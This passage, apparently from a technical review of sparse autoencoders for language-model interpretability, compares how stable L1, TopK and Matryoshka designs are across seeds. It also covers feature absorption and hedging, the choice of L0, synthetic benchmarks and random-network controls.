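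Gerasimov and colleagues then built artificial data to show how this could happen. Each data point is the sum of eight features from a known set of 100 in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features have unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lie in one plane. TopK autoencoders found the first 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time.

Features in a plane are hard to tell apart because any two that aren't parallel can produce every vector in it. If an input contains the features at 0° and 60°, their sum is a vector of length 1.73 at 30°. A single latent at 30° reconstructs it perfectly and leaves another latent free for something else. The uniqueness theorems require a spark above 16 to guarantee uniqueness with eight active latents, but this dictionary's spark is at most 3.

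But different angles within the plane can't fully explain the low recurrence. Twenty evenly spaced directions in a plane are only 18 degrees apart, so every latent would have a match well within the 46 degrees the threshold allows. The latents must cluster in different parts of the plane or point partly out of it, as they would if they mixed in other features.

Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the example shows only one possible cause of instability in language models. If it is the main cause, a researcher can trust that a group of unstable latents covers a real region of the activation space, but not the meaning of any single latent.

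### Frequent features recur more reliably

Song and colleagues report higher agreement. On Pythia-160M, TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents had a mean matched cosine of 0.82. On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents, the mean was 0.79. They trained each autoencoder on 500 million tokens, using three seeds for Pythia and two for Gemma.

The agreement rises steadily with how often a feature fires. These are the results for the TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M:

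| Activations per million tokens | Matched pairs | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Very rare latents barely affect this average because there are so few of them. In a dictionary with thousands of rare latents, their lower scores would reduce the average sharply.

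A frequent feature has more training examples than a rare one, and learning it reduces the total error more. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect frequent features to recur. It assumes that a language model's representations are sparse sums of fixed features. Under certain conditions, a dictionary that is too small to hold all the features, but close to optimal for its size, contains the most common ones. Two such dictionaries would therefore share the most common features, even if all their other features differed. In a test on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 latents also appeared in all the larger ones, up to 131,072 latents. This supports the theory, although the theorem assumes that training gets close to the best possible dictionary.

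How often a latent fires doesn't reliably predict whether it will appear under another seed. Paulo and Belrose found that the rarest latents usually had no counterpart in other runs, but neither did many that fired more often than the latents found in every run.

Song and colleagues also checked whether similar directions have similar meanings. They had a language model rate how similar the explanations of matched latents were, on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while those below about 0.11 averaged 1.7.

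### Whether L1 or TopK is more stable

Studies disagree about which sparsity method produces more reproducible features. Paulo and Belrose found that GPT-2 autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty shared more features across seeds than TopK autoencoders did, even at similar sparsity. They cite two earlier studies in which GPT-2 autoencoders with an L1 penalty and fewer latents shared more than 90% of their features. Gerasimov and colleagues also found a large advantage for L1, but Song and colleagues found the opposite on both of their models.

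| Study and model | Latents | Measure | L1 | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | 16,384 | Stable latents | 81% | 52% |
| Song and colleagues, Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Mean matched cosine | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | 65,536 | Mean matched cosine | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Choi and colleagues, Pythia-160M, L0 near 64 | 12,288 | Mean matched cosine | 0.85 | 0.71 |
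| Choi and colleagues, GPT-2, L0 near 32 | 12,288 | Mean matched cosine | 0.42 | 0.80 |

The choice of metric doesn't explain the conflict. Choi and colleagues used essentially the same measure as Song and colleagues, also trained on 500 million tokens, and included Pythia-160M. They compared the two methods on Pythia-160M and GPT-2 at three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity. L1 had the higher mean matched cosine in 16 of 18 comparisons and the higher activation correlation in 15, so its advantage isn't limited to decoder directions.

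Dictionary size doesn't explain it either. Gerasimov and colleagues used the same number of latents as Song and colleagues did on Pythia, and Choi and colleagues used somewhat fewer. L1 can also have a clear lead at all three sizes Choi and colleagues tested.

Dead and rare latents are a better explanation. L1 lost only two comparisons, both on GPT-2 at the strongest sparsity, and both L1 autoencoders had many dead latents. In the worse case, 7,243 of 12,288 latents were dead, and the mean matched cosine was 0.42. A latent that never fires stays close to its random starting direction, so its best match has a cosine not far above 0.1. For the overall mean to reach 0.42, the living latents must have averaged between 0.8 and 0.9, which is at least as good as TopK's 0.80.

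Song and colleagues' results fit this account. Their L1 autoencoders had many latents that fired rarely or never, and these contributed little to the average. Their gated autoencoders, which also use an L1 penalty but had fewer dead latents, scored 0.74 on Pythia, much closer to TopK. JumpReLU autoencoders scored 0.74 on Gemma but only 0.49 on Pythia, where they had many dead latents. Such a large difference within one design suggests that training details matter as much as the sparsity method.

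Tuning may also have affected the results. For each design, Song and colleagues chose the setting with the highest mean matched cosine. On Pythia, these settings were the strongest L1 penalty and the smallest $k$ they tried, so both methods might have done better outside the tested range. Strong penalties usually create more dead latents, so if dead latents were the problem, it is odd that the strongest L1 penalty did best. The weaker penalties may have left far too many latents active on each input. Counting the active and dead latents at each setting would show whether this is right.

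### Stability at the same reconstruction quality

L1 may be more stable partly because it reconstructs less of the input. Unstable latents contribute little to explained variance, so an autoencoder that leaves out the hardest part of the signal could avoid many of them. The results of Gerasimov and colleagues on GPT-2 show the trade-off:

| Autoencoder | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
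|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

At an L0 of just over 60, L1 has far fewer unstable latents than TopK but explains 83.3% of the variance, compared with 89.2% for TopK. The second and third rows are a better comparison because their explained variance is almost equal. L1 is still more stable there, but the gap in stable latents shrinks from 29 percentage points to about 15, and L1 needs nearly three times as many active latents.

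The measurements by Choi and colleagues allow the same comparison. For autoencoders on Pythia-160M with 3,072 latents, about 128 of them active at a time, the mean matched cosine was 0.84 for L1 and 0.70 for TopK. But TopK explained 95% of the variance, compared with 90% for L1. With 32 active latents, TopK also explained 90%, and its mean matched cosine rose to 0.84, so L1 had no advantage on this model when the reconstructions were equally good. L1 kept part of its advantage on GPT-2, where its mean matched cosine was 0.87 with 91% of the variance explained, compared with 0.83 at 89% and 0.80 at 92% for TopK.

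L1 might keep an advantage for at least two reasons. Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK makes training less predictable because a tiny change in the input can switch one latent off and another on. L1 can also break ties that TopK leaves open, such as the one between the two codes for the input $(2, 1)$ in the earlier example. Breaking ties can make runs agree more often, but they may agree on the wrong code.

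L1's advantage doesn't extend to the two vision models Choi and colleagues tested, CLIP and DINOv2, where TopK had the higher mean matched cosine in 13 of 18 comparisons. Only one of the L1 autoencoders for these models had more than 30 dead latents, so dead latents can't explain the reversal.

A fair comparison of autoencoder designs would use the same model, layer, training data, number of latents and method for reviving dead latents. It couldn't match both L0 and explained variance, because TopK generally reconstructs better at the same L0. Researchers could train each design at several sparsity levels and plot stability against explained variance and against L0. Song and colleagues selected only the most stable setting of each design, which can mean comparing autoencoders that reconstruct very different amounts of the input.

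The test should also report dead latents separately and compare the others at similar firing rates. If one design has 5,000 common features and another has the same 5,000 plus 5,000 rare ones, the second will have lower average agreement across seeds even if the common features are equally reproducible in both. Reporting the number of recurring features as well as their share would reveal this.

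## How penalty strength and dictionary size change the features

Before training, researchers choose how strongly to enforce sparsity and how many latents to train. Both choices can change what an individual latent represents, but a comparison between seeds holds them fixed.

### Why reconstruction error can't choose the penalty

The usual way to choose a setting is to try several values and keep the one with the lowest error. For a sparsity penalty, this always favours the weakest one. Suppose code A has the lowest loss when $\lambda$ is 2, and code B has the lowest loss when $\lambda$ is 1. If $E$ is a code's reconstruction error and $S$ is its total activation, then

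$$E_A + 2S_A \le E_B + 2S_B \qquad \text{and} \qquad E_B + S_B \le E_A + S_A$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $S_A \le S_B$, and the second then gives $E_B \le E_A$. Weakening the penalty therefore never increases the reconstruction error. Raising the TopK limit from 32 to 64 active latents doesn't increase it either, because every code allowed under the lower limit is still allowed.

This argument assumes that training finds the best code, but real autoencoders show the same pattern. On GPT-2, raising TopK's $k$ from 32 to 64 increased explained variance and reduced stability. The trend continued at $k = 80$, where Gerasimov and colleagues measured an explained variance of 0.902 and found 50% of the latents stable and 12% unstable.

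TetrisCNN kept the same branches over a wide range of penalty strengths, so the penalty didn't need exact tuning. Among the autoencoders in the GPT-2 comparison, JumpReLU came closest to this consistency, with its share of stable latents staying between 60% and 62% as L0 rose from 29 to 93. At an L0 of 93, it explained as much variance as TopK did with $k = 80$.

### Agreement at different sparsities and sizes

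Paulo and Belrose found the same trend for TopK on Pythia-160M. Two runs with different seeds shared fewer latents as $k$ or the total number of latents rose, while longer training increased the overlap. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a stricter limit on active latents leaves runs fewer ways to differ. A larger $k$ may also let a run represent more of the weak patterns that unstable latents tend to represent.

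Song and colleagues argue that agreement between runs suffers when $k$ is either too large or too small. If it is too large, several similar latents can represent the same feature, and different runs learn different ones. If it is too small, latents have to merge features or leave some out.

The researchers tested TopK autoencoders with 40 latents on synthetic data with 40 features, eight active at a time, in eight dimensions. The learned features matched the true ones best at $k = 8$, and the match worsened faster below 8 than above it. For real data, where the true number of active features is unknown, they suggest erring on the high side with $k$, by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.5.

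The experiment is weak evidence about agreement between runs, because it measured only the match to the true features. Song and colleagues warn that too small a $k$ may give consistent but incomplete features. The data are also an odd choice, because any eight directions in general position can reconstruct any point in eight dimensions, so at $k = 8$ almost every dictionary allows a perfect reconstruction. The uniqueness theorem would need a spark above 16, but in eight dimensions the spark can't exceed 9.

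Their language-model results give some direct support. On Gemma-2-2B, they tried values of $k$ from 20 to 640, and TopK agreement was highest at 80. On Pythia-160M, the smallest $k$ did best, so the results showed no decline at the low end.

Song and colleagues also varied the size of the dictionary on synthetic data. With 160 latents for 80 features, the best-matching latents had an average cosine of 0.95 with the true features, but the average cosine between runs was only 0.77. The surplus latents were often near-copies, and they differed from run to run.

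With 80 latents for 800 features in 20 dimensions, the average absolute cosine was 0.74 with the true features and 0.62 between runs. The 0.74 is only about 0.07 above chance, because the closest of 800 random directions in 20 dimensions has an absolute cosine of about 0.67.

A dictionary of any size can have spare latents for common topics and too few for rare ones. When Song and colleagues divided the features into groups that appeared with different frequencies, the number of latents per group grew roughly as the frequency to the power 1.34, so a group that appeared twice as often got about 2.5 times as many latents.

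### Absorption

Sparsity pressure can also cause a latent that otherwise seems easy to interpret to stay inactive on some inputs where it should activate. Suppose a language model has a general feature for words that start with S and a specific feature for the word "short", and their directions are perpendicular and have length one. The specific feature never appears without the general one, so the input for "short" is $(1, 1)$.

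The L1 penalty is 2 for two separate latents and 1.41 for one merged latent that reconstructs the input equally well, as in the earlier example of two features that always appear together. The penalty therefore favours a code in which the merged latent fires on "short" and the general latent doesn't. The general latent still fires on every other word that starts with S.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption. They prove that a gradual shift towards absorption lowers the penalty at every step. In their version, the cost falls from 2 to 1 because the merged direction can be longer than one. With directions of length one, the cost after a shift of size $\delta$ is

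$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

which still falls steadily, from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. Fixing the length of the decoder directions weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. TopK has no L1 cost, but absorption frees one of its $k$ places for something else.

Chanin and colleagues first demonstrated absorption with four perpendicular features. The first appeared on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, an autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered all four. When the second feature could appear only alongside the first, the latent for the first feature stopped firing on inputs that contained both. With directions of length one, this would lower the average penalty for the pair only from 0.30 to 0.27, so even a small saving can cause absorption.

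Absorption can also be partial. When the general feature's strength varied, its latent still fired alongside the specific one, but typically at about 0.2 instead of 1. When the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent fired at 0.67 on inputs that contained both.

For language models, researchers used the task of naming a word's first letter, because the right answer is always known. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the letter from the activations of Gemma-2-2B, then looked for the autoencoder latent closest to the probe. In one of Google's Gemma Scope autoencoders, a latent for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most words that begin with S but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word fired instead.

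The "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting it to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the answer S. When the probe's direction was removed from the latent first, setting it to zero had almost no effect, so the language model was using the part of the latent that lay along the probe's direction.

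To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues took words that the probe classified correctly but for which none of the main latents for the letter activated. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent pointed partly along the probe's direction and had by far the largest effect on the answer. Every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, showed absorption, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser autoencoders. Their count is probably too low, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases in which several latents absorb the feature together. It also covers only spelling, where words have an unusually clear hierarchy.

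Absorption probably isn't the main reason that different seeds learn different features. Paulo and Belrose point out that lowering L0 increases absorption but also increases the overlap between seeds. Two runs could even learn exactly the same "starts with S" latent that fails to fire on "short".

### When too few latents can fire

Absorption occurs only when features form a hierarchy, but a low L0 can also distort features that don't. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) prove in *Sparse but Wrong* that if some inputs contain more features than the autoencoder can activate, the true dictionary doesn't minimise reconstruction error.

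In a small example, two perpendicular features are each present half the time, independently and with strength 1, but only one latent can fire per input. The true dictionary has an error of 1 whenever both features are present, so its average error is 0.25. Tilting the first latent about 32 degrees towards the second feature lowers the average error to about 0.10. The tilted latent reconstructs the first feature slightly less well when that feature appears alone, but it captures most of the input when both are present.

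Their proof also shows that the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum, so gradient descent moves away from it. In one experiment, they started an autoencoder at the exact solution for five features, of which two were active on average, and set L0 to 1.8. When four of the features were positively correlated with the fifth, their latents all took on some of its direction. When the correlation was negative, they took on some of the opposite direction, and with no correlation there was no mixing.

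The proof doesn't fully explain this pattern because it leaves out biases. Without biases, features mix positively whenever they appear together, even if they are independent, as in the small case above. A decoder bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so a latent has to correct only for departures from that average. This is probably why the sign of the correlation mattered in the experiment.

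A larger test used 50 randomly correlated features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. Autoencoders recovered the features exactly at an L0 of 11. At 18, many latents were still correct, but at 5, every latent was a mixture of features. The mean squared error at an L0 of 5 was 2.73 for the trained autoencoder and 4.88 for one with the true features. Researchers often compare designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and the true dictionary would look worse than the wrong one on such a plot.

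Setting L0 too low is also hard to undo. Autoencoders that started with an L0 of 20 and gradually moved to 11 found the right features, but those that started at 2 still had many wrong ones after moving to 11. Researchers who adjust L0 during training should therefore start with a high value.

### Choosing L0 for a language model

Nobody knows how many features are active in a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect way to find the correct L0. If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their decoder directions become more alike. The average absolute cosine between pairs of these directions should therefore be lowest near the correct L0, as it was in the synthetic tests.

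They trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Most used BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. The average cosine similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Across more than 100 tasks, classifiers that used only a few latents at a time also performed best at an L0 near 200. Most of the published autoencoders they checked had an L0 below 100.

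The test is better at ruling out low L0 values than at finding the best one. On one Gemma layer, the cosine stayed almost flat over a wide range of L0 values above 200. The test also assumes that the true features have nearly perpendicular directions, but a language model might well represent related concepts with similar directions. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, which suggests that no single L0 suits every latent.

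Other criteria favour different values, even on the same language model:

| What the autoencoder should do well on Gemma-2-2B | Best L0 |
|---|---|
| Agree between seeds, layer 12 (Song and colleagues) | 80 |
| Classify text from a few latents, layer 12 (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso) | About 200 |
| Identify a word's first letter, layers 0–12 (Chanin and colleagues) | 25–50 |
| Identify a word's first letter, layers 13–25 (Chanin and colleagues) | 50–100 |
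| Change the model's answer about the first letter, layers 0–9 (Chanin and colleagues) | 75–150 |

These studies used different designs and dictionary sizes, so their numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the numbers differ enough to cast doubt on a single correct L0. In the first-letter task, a low L0 gave latents that rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones, while a high L0 gave latents that missed fewer of the right words but fired on more of the wrong ones. The best compromise also differed between letters, and a rare letter such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

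Agreement and correctness may also peak at different sparsity levels. If 200 is close to the right value for layer 12, the most reproducible dictionaries that Song and colleagues found there were too sparse, and some of the recurring features may have been mixtures.

### When the dictionary is too small

A dictionary with fewer latents than there are features has a similar problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso named feature hedging in a 2025 paper. If the autoencoder has only one latent for the same two independent features, the average error is 0.5 when the latent points along either feature and 0.25 when it points halfway between them. Allowing more latents to fire can't help, because there is only one.

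*Sparse but Wrong* combines the two problems by training 25 latents on the 50-feature data. The best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are active on average. Even at that L0, the latents contained traces of the features that had no latent of their own. A smaller dictionary therefore needs a lower L0, but choosing the best L0 doesn't remove the hedging.

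Language models probably represent far more features than any current autoencoder has latents, so some hedging seems likely at every dictionary size. Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but lowers agreement between seeds, and in measurements by Chanin and colleagues it also increased absorption.

### Splitting, stitching and meta-autoencoders

In a wider dictionary, several specific latents often replace one general latent. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. For example, one Gemma Scope autoencoder has one latent for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a lowercase l. Chanin and colleagues detected such splits by training a classifier on one latent and then adding a second latent. The second latent raised the F1 score by about 0.08 for L, but by less than 0.01 for N, which hadn't split.

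Splitting reduces the sparsity penalty in the same way as absorption. With enough latents, the autoencoder can use one latent for "capital L" instead of activating one for "L" and another for "capital letter". The latents for capital and lowercase "L" together still cover the general "L" category, so someone who finds both can reconstruct it. The gaps in an absorbed feature, by contrast, are much harder to notice.

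In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary size gives a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into simpler ones). They tested completeness and atomicity with two new methods.

The first, stitching, moves latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Suppose the input is $(1, 1)$ and the smaller autoencoder has only a horizontal latent, so it outputs $(1, 0)$ with a squared error of 1. Adding a vertical latent from the larger one cuts the error to zero, so the smaller dictionary was missing the vertical direction. Adding a second horizontal latent instead gives $(2, 0)$ and raises the error to 2, although replacing the original latent with it would leave the error at 1.

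Leask and colleagues found that larger autoencoders contain both new features and different versions of features in smaller ones. Adding some latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one improved it, which shows that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Other latents carried much the same information as the smaller autoencoder's existing latents and worked only as replacements for them.

The second method, the meta-autoencoder, tests whether latents are atomic. It is a sparse autoencoder trained to rebuild each decoder direction of another autoencoder from a smaller set of directions. Leask and colleagues found that many latents break down into parts that make sense. *A is for Absorption* cites an example from an earlier version of this work, in which a latent for "Einstein" had parts for "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Absorption would produce the "starts with E" part,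 since the name always starts with that letter.

But even if a direction splits neatly into parts, the language model may not build it from those parts. The diagonal $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ is always a weighted sum of the horizontal and the vertical, even if the model uses it as a single feature. A meta-autoencoder also has its own size and sparsity, so the parts it finds depend on the same kinds of choices as the latents it is meant to explain.

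### Whether several levels can all be real

Features can change with dictionary size and still be real. "Animal", "dog" and "spaniel" are all real categories, and a language model could use all three. A small dictionary might learn "dog" and a large one "spaniel" without either being wrong. Paulo and Belrose similarly view the categories an autoencoder finds as ones that can be divided further.

This reply answers the objection from splitting better than the one from absorption. "Words that start with S, except 'short'" isn't a coarser or finer version of a natural category, and neither is a latent that contains a little of every feature that correlates with its own. The reply also doesn't explain why two runs with the same dictionary size and sparsity often learn different features.

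Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced in 2025, learn dictionaries of several sizes at once, with the smaller ones nested inside the larger ones. The first group of latents has to reconstruct the input by itself, the first two groups have to reconstruct it together, and so on. The training loss adds up the errors from every dictionary. This encourages the early latents to represent general features and leaves the details to later ones.

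The absorption example shows how this can help. Suppose the inner dictionary contains only the general latent and the outer one contains both. On the input $(1, 1)$, the inner dictionary has an error of 1 if the general latent fires and 2 if it doesn't. Absorption still lowers the L1 norm by 0.59, but it now adds 1 to the reconstruction error, so it lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is above about 1.7.

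The inner dictionary is also very small, so it is prone to hedging. With the frequencies from the four-feature experiment, the best single latent for this pair would tilt about 13 degrees from the general feature towards the specific one. The outer level may reduce this tilt, since a latent that points exactly along the general feature is more useful there. The actual tilt depends on each level's weight in training.

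Learning the levels together hasn't consistently made individual latents more reproducible. Song and colleagues found that Matryoshka autoencoders had a mean matched cosine of 0.63 on Pythia-160M and 0.58 on Gemma-2-2B, while ordinary BatchTopK autoencoders with the same $k$ scored 0.77 and 0.74. Gerasimov and colleagues had better results with a related design, which trains one dictionary at several values of $k$ instead of several sizes. On GPT-2, 72% of its latents were stable, compared with 56% for a TopK autoencoder that explained about the same share of the variance.

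## Tests of whether the features are real

The most direct test is to generate data from known features, train an autoencoder on that data and compare its dictionary with the true features. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers test autoencoders trained on its activations indirectly, by comparing them with random controls and trying them on tasks where real features should help.

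### Scoring against known features

In the 16-feature experiment of Song and colleagues, the TopK autoencoder had the right number of latents and the right $k$. Its mean matched cosine with the true features was 0.97, against 0.63 for a standard autoencoder with a sparsity penalty. A score of 0.63 is close to no recovery, because two unrelated sets of 16 directions in eight dimensions would score roughly 0.6 under the same matching. The standard autoencoder had reached 0.72 earlier in training.

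For both designs, agreement between seeds rose and fell with the match to the true features. Song and colleagues therefore propose agreement as a substitute measure when the true features are unknown. But the two measures can differ when the number of latents is wrong. In the earlier test with 160 latents for 80 features, the match to the true features was 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77.

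The match to the truth uses only the best latent for each of the 80 features, while agreement between runs averages over all 160 latents. If errors in different runs are unrelated, two latents that each have a cosine of 0.95 with the same feature have a cosine of about 0.90 with each other. The other 80 latents would then need to average about 0.64 to bring the mean down to 0.77. Low agreement therefore doesn't prove that an autoencoder has failed, since half of its dictionary can be right while the rest varies. With too few latents, both scores fell.

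High agreement between runs doesn't prove that they recovered the true features either. In the earlier example of hedging, a single latent has one best direction, halfway between two independent features. Every run that trains properly converges to it, so agreement is perfect. The latent's cosine with each true feature is only 0.71, but that is above the usual cut-off of 0.7, so it would count as a match for both.

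Comparing directions also leaves out the activations, which can be wrong even when every direction is right, as in the earlier example from Cui and colleagues.

### Larger synthetic benchmarks

Korznikov and colleagues got their low recovery rates on data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but found only three of the 3,200 features, while TopK found 99.9% of them. With more realistic, unequal frequencies, TopK found 43% of the features, and all the designs found mainly the most common ones.

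These features were independent, which makes the task easier than it probably is in a language model. The benchmark in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) has 16,384 features, some of them correlated, in 768 dimensions. About two-thirds belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature can appear only alongside a more general one, as "golden retriever" does with "dog". The autoencoders have only 4,096 latents, because autoencoders for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

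Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each latent as a detector for the feature it matched best and calculated its F1 score, which combines precision (how many of its activations are correct) with recall (how many of the feature's appearances it catches). The best average was about 0.88. If precision and recall are equal, about one activation in eight is wrong. Logistic regression on the same data reached 0.974, but unlike the autoencoders, it had labelled examples of each feature, so its result mainly shows that the information was available in the data.

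Autoencoders that reconstructed well again did not necessarily find the true features. Matching pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the lowest reconstruction error but matched the true features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, these autoencoders explained more of the variance but matched the features less well. Matryoshka autoencoders matched the features best, despite reconstructing poorly. They were less reproducible than BatchTopK in the seed comparison by Song and colleagues, so the most reproducible design may not be the most accurate.

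The ranking of designs is unsettled. Korznikov and colleagues tested four designs on the same benchmark and found that TopK recovered features best and Matryoshka worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test plain TopK, and the two teams scored recovery differently. In one variant of the benchmark, where the strength of each feature varied more, the L1 autoencoder's directions matched the true directions best.

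Every feature in these benchmarks is a fixed direction, as the theory behind sparse autoencoders assumes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore regard their benchmark as a minimum standard, since a design that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a real language model. Success would be weaker evidence than failure, because real models may not meet the same assumptions.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

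A network with random weights has learned nothing, so the latents of an autoencoder trained on its activations can't represent learned features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used such networks as a control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights.

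A language model then wrote explanations for 100 latents from each autoencoder. To score an explanation, the model used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the latent. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. The scores differed more for small models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores distinguished trained one-layer networks from random ones.

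In a further control, each token received a new random vector every time it appeared, and scores fell to near chance. This suggests that random networks do so well because they still turn the same word into similar activations each time. A latent can then respond to one word, and an explanation such as "the word 'cat'" is correct and easy to test.

Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random networks they still responded to only one or a few. A high score therefore shows that a latent follows a pattern someone can describe, but the pattern may come from the text rather than from anything the model has learned.

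Seed stability separates trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a randomly initialised GPT-2, few latents recurred reliably across seeds. With the trained GPT-2, a large share stayed stable over a wide range of matching thresholds. Automatic explanations could still score highly for the random network.

Latents for single words didn't recur, which is a little surprising. This is possibly because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, roughly three times the number of latents, and different runs grouped the tokens differently. The control shows that the autoencoder and the text don't produce stable latents by themselves. But a particular stable latent could still be wrong, because a mixture of features can be just as stable as a true feature.

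### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. Their frozen-decoder baseline keeps every decoder direction at its random starting value and trains the encoder. The frozen-encoder baseline keeps the encoder weights random and trains the decoder and the activation thresholds. The soft-frozen version lets each decoder direction turn up to about 37 degrees from its starting direction (a cosine of at least 0.8).

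These are the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 160:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

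Probing measures how accurately a simple classifier can detect a concept, such as the language of a text, from a few latents. The causal editing test, RAVEL, replaces some of the latent activations for one word with those for another. For example, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language. The score averages success at making the intended change and success at avoiding others.

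No single baseline does well on every test, so Korznikov and colleagues go too far in concluding that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing and the soft-frozen one on editing. They report an automatic interpretability score of 0.88 for the soft-frozen version, against 0.90 for the trained one. Across all their models, layers and designs, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Some of the other comparisons may have missed real differences because they used only three seeds each.

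The soft-frozen baseline can also learn more than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting direction has almost no chance of falling within 37 degrees of a given feature. This makes a close match very unlikely but still allows partial alignment. With a stricter limit of 0.95, the highest possible cosine with a perpendicular feature is about 0.31, and the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681.

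The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner control, and it scores 0.554 on editing. That is only slightly better than an edit that changes nothing, which would score 0.5 because it fails to make the intended change but leaves everything else alone. Against that baseline, the editing test is uninformative for the other two layers studied, one in Gemma and one in Llama-3-8B, where even the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51–0.53.

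On one-latent probing, however, the frozen decoder came within 0.03 of the trained autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that in a dictionary of 73,728 latents, some will track a concept by chance. A researcher who searches for the best latent can therefore find a fairly good one even if its direction is random.

### How reliable the benchmarks are

The probing test comes from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the SAEBench tests five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the evaluation seed. For one-latent probing, scores from two single runs have to differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable, and the gap between the trained autoencoder and the one with a frozen decoder is smaller than that. With five latents, the threshold is 0.012 and the gap is 0.052, so training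 the decoder does seem to help.

A repeatable test may still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin built synthetic versions of three of the tests and applied them to 35 autoencoders trained on data from *SynthSAEBench*. The table shows how well each test's ranking of the autoencoders agreed with a ranking by similarity to the true feature directions. A value of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

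| Test | Latents used | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for single features | 1 | 0.70 |
| Sparse probing for single features | 16 | 0.49 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 10 | −0.03 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 500 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 10 | 0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 500 | −0.64 |

Targeted probe perturbation switches off the latents most closely tied to one category, such as a profession, and checks that classifiers for related categories still work. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased examples, such as a set in which every doctor is male. It then switches off the latents associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

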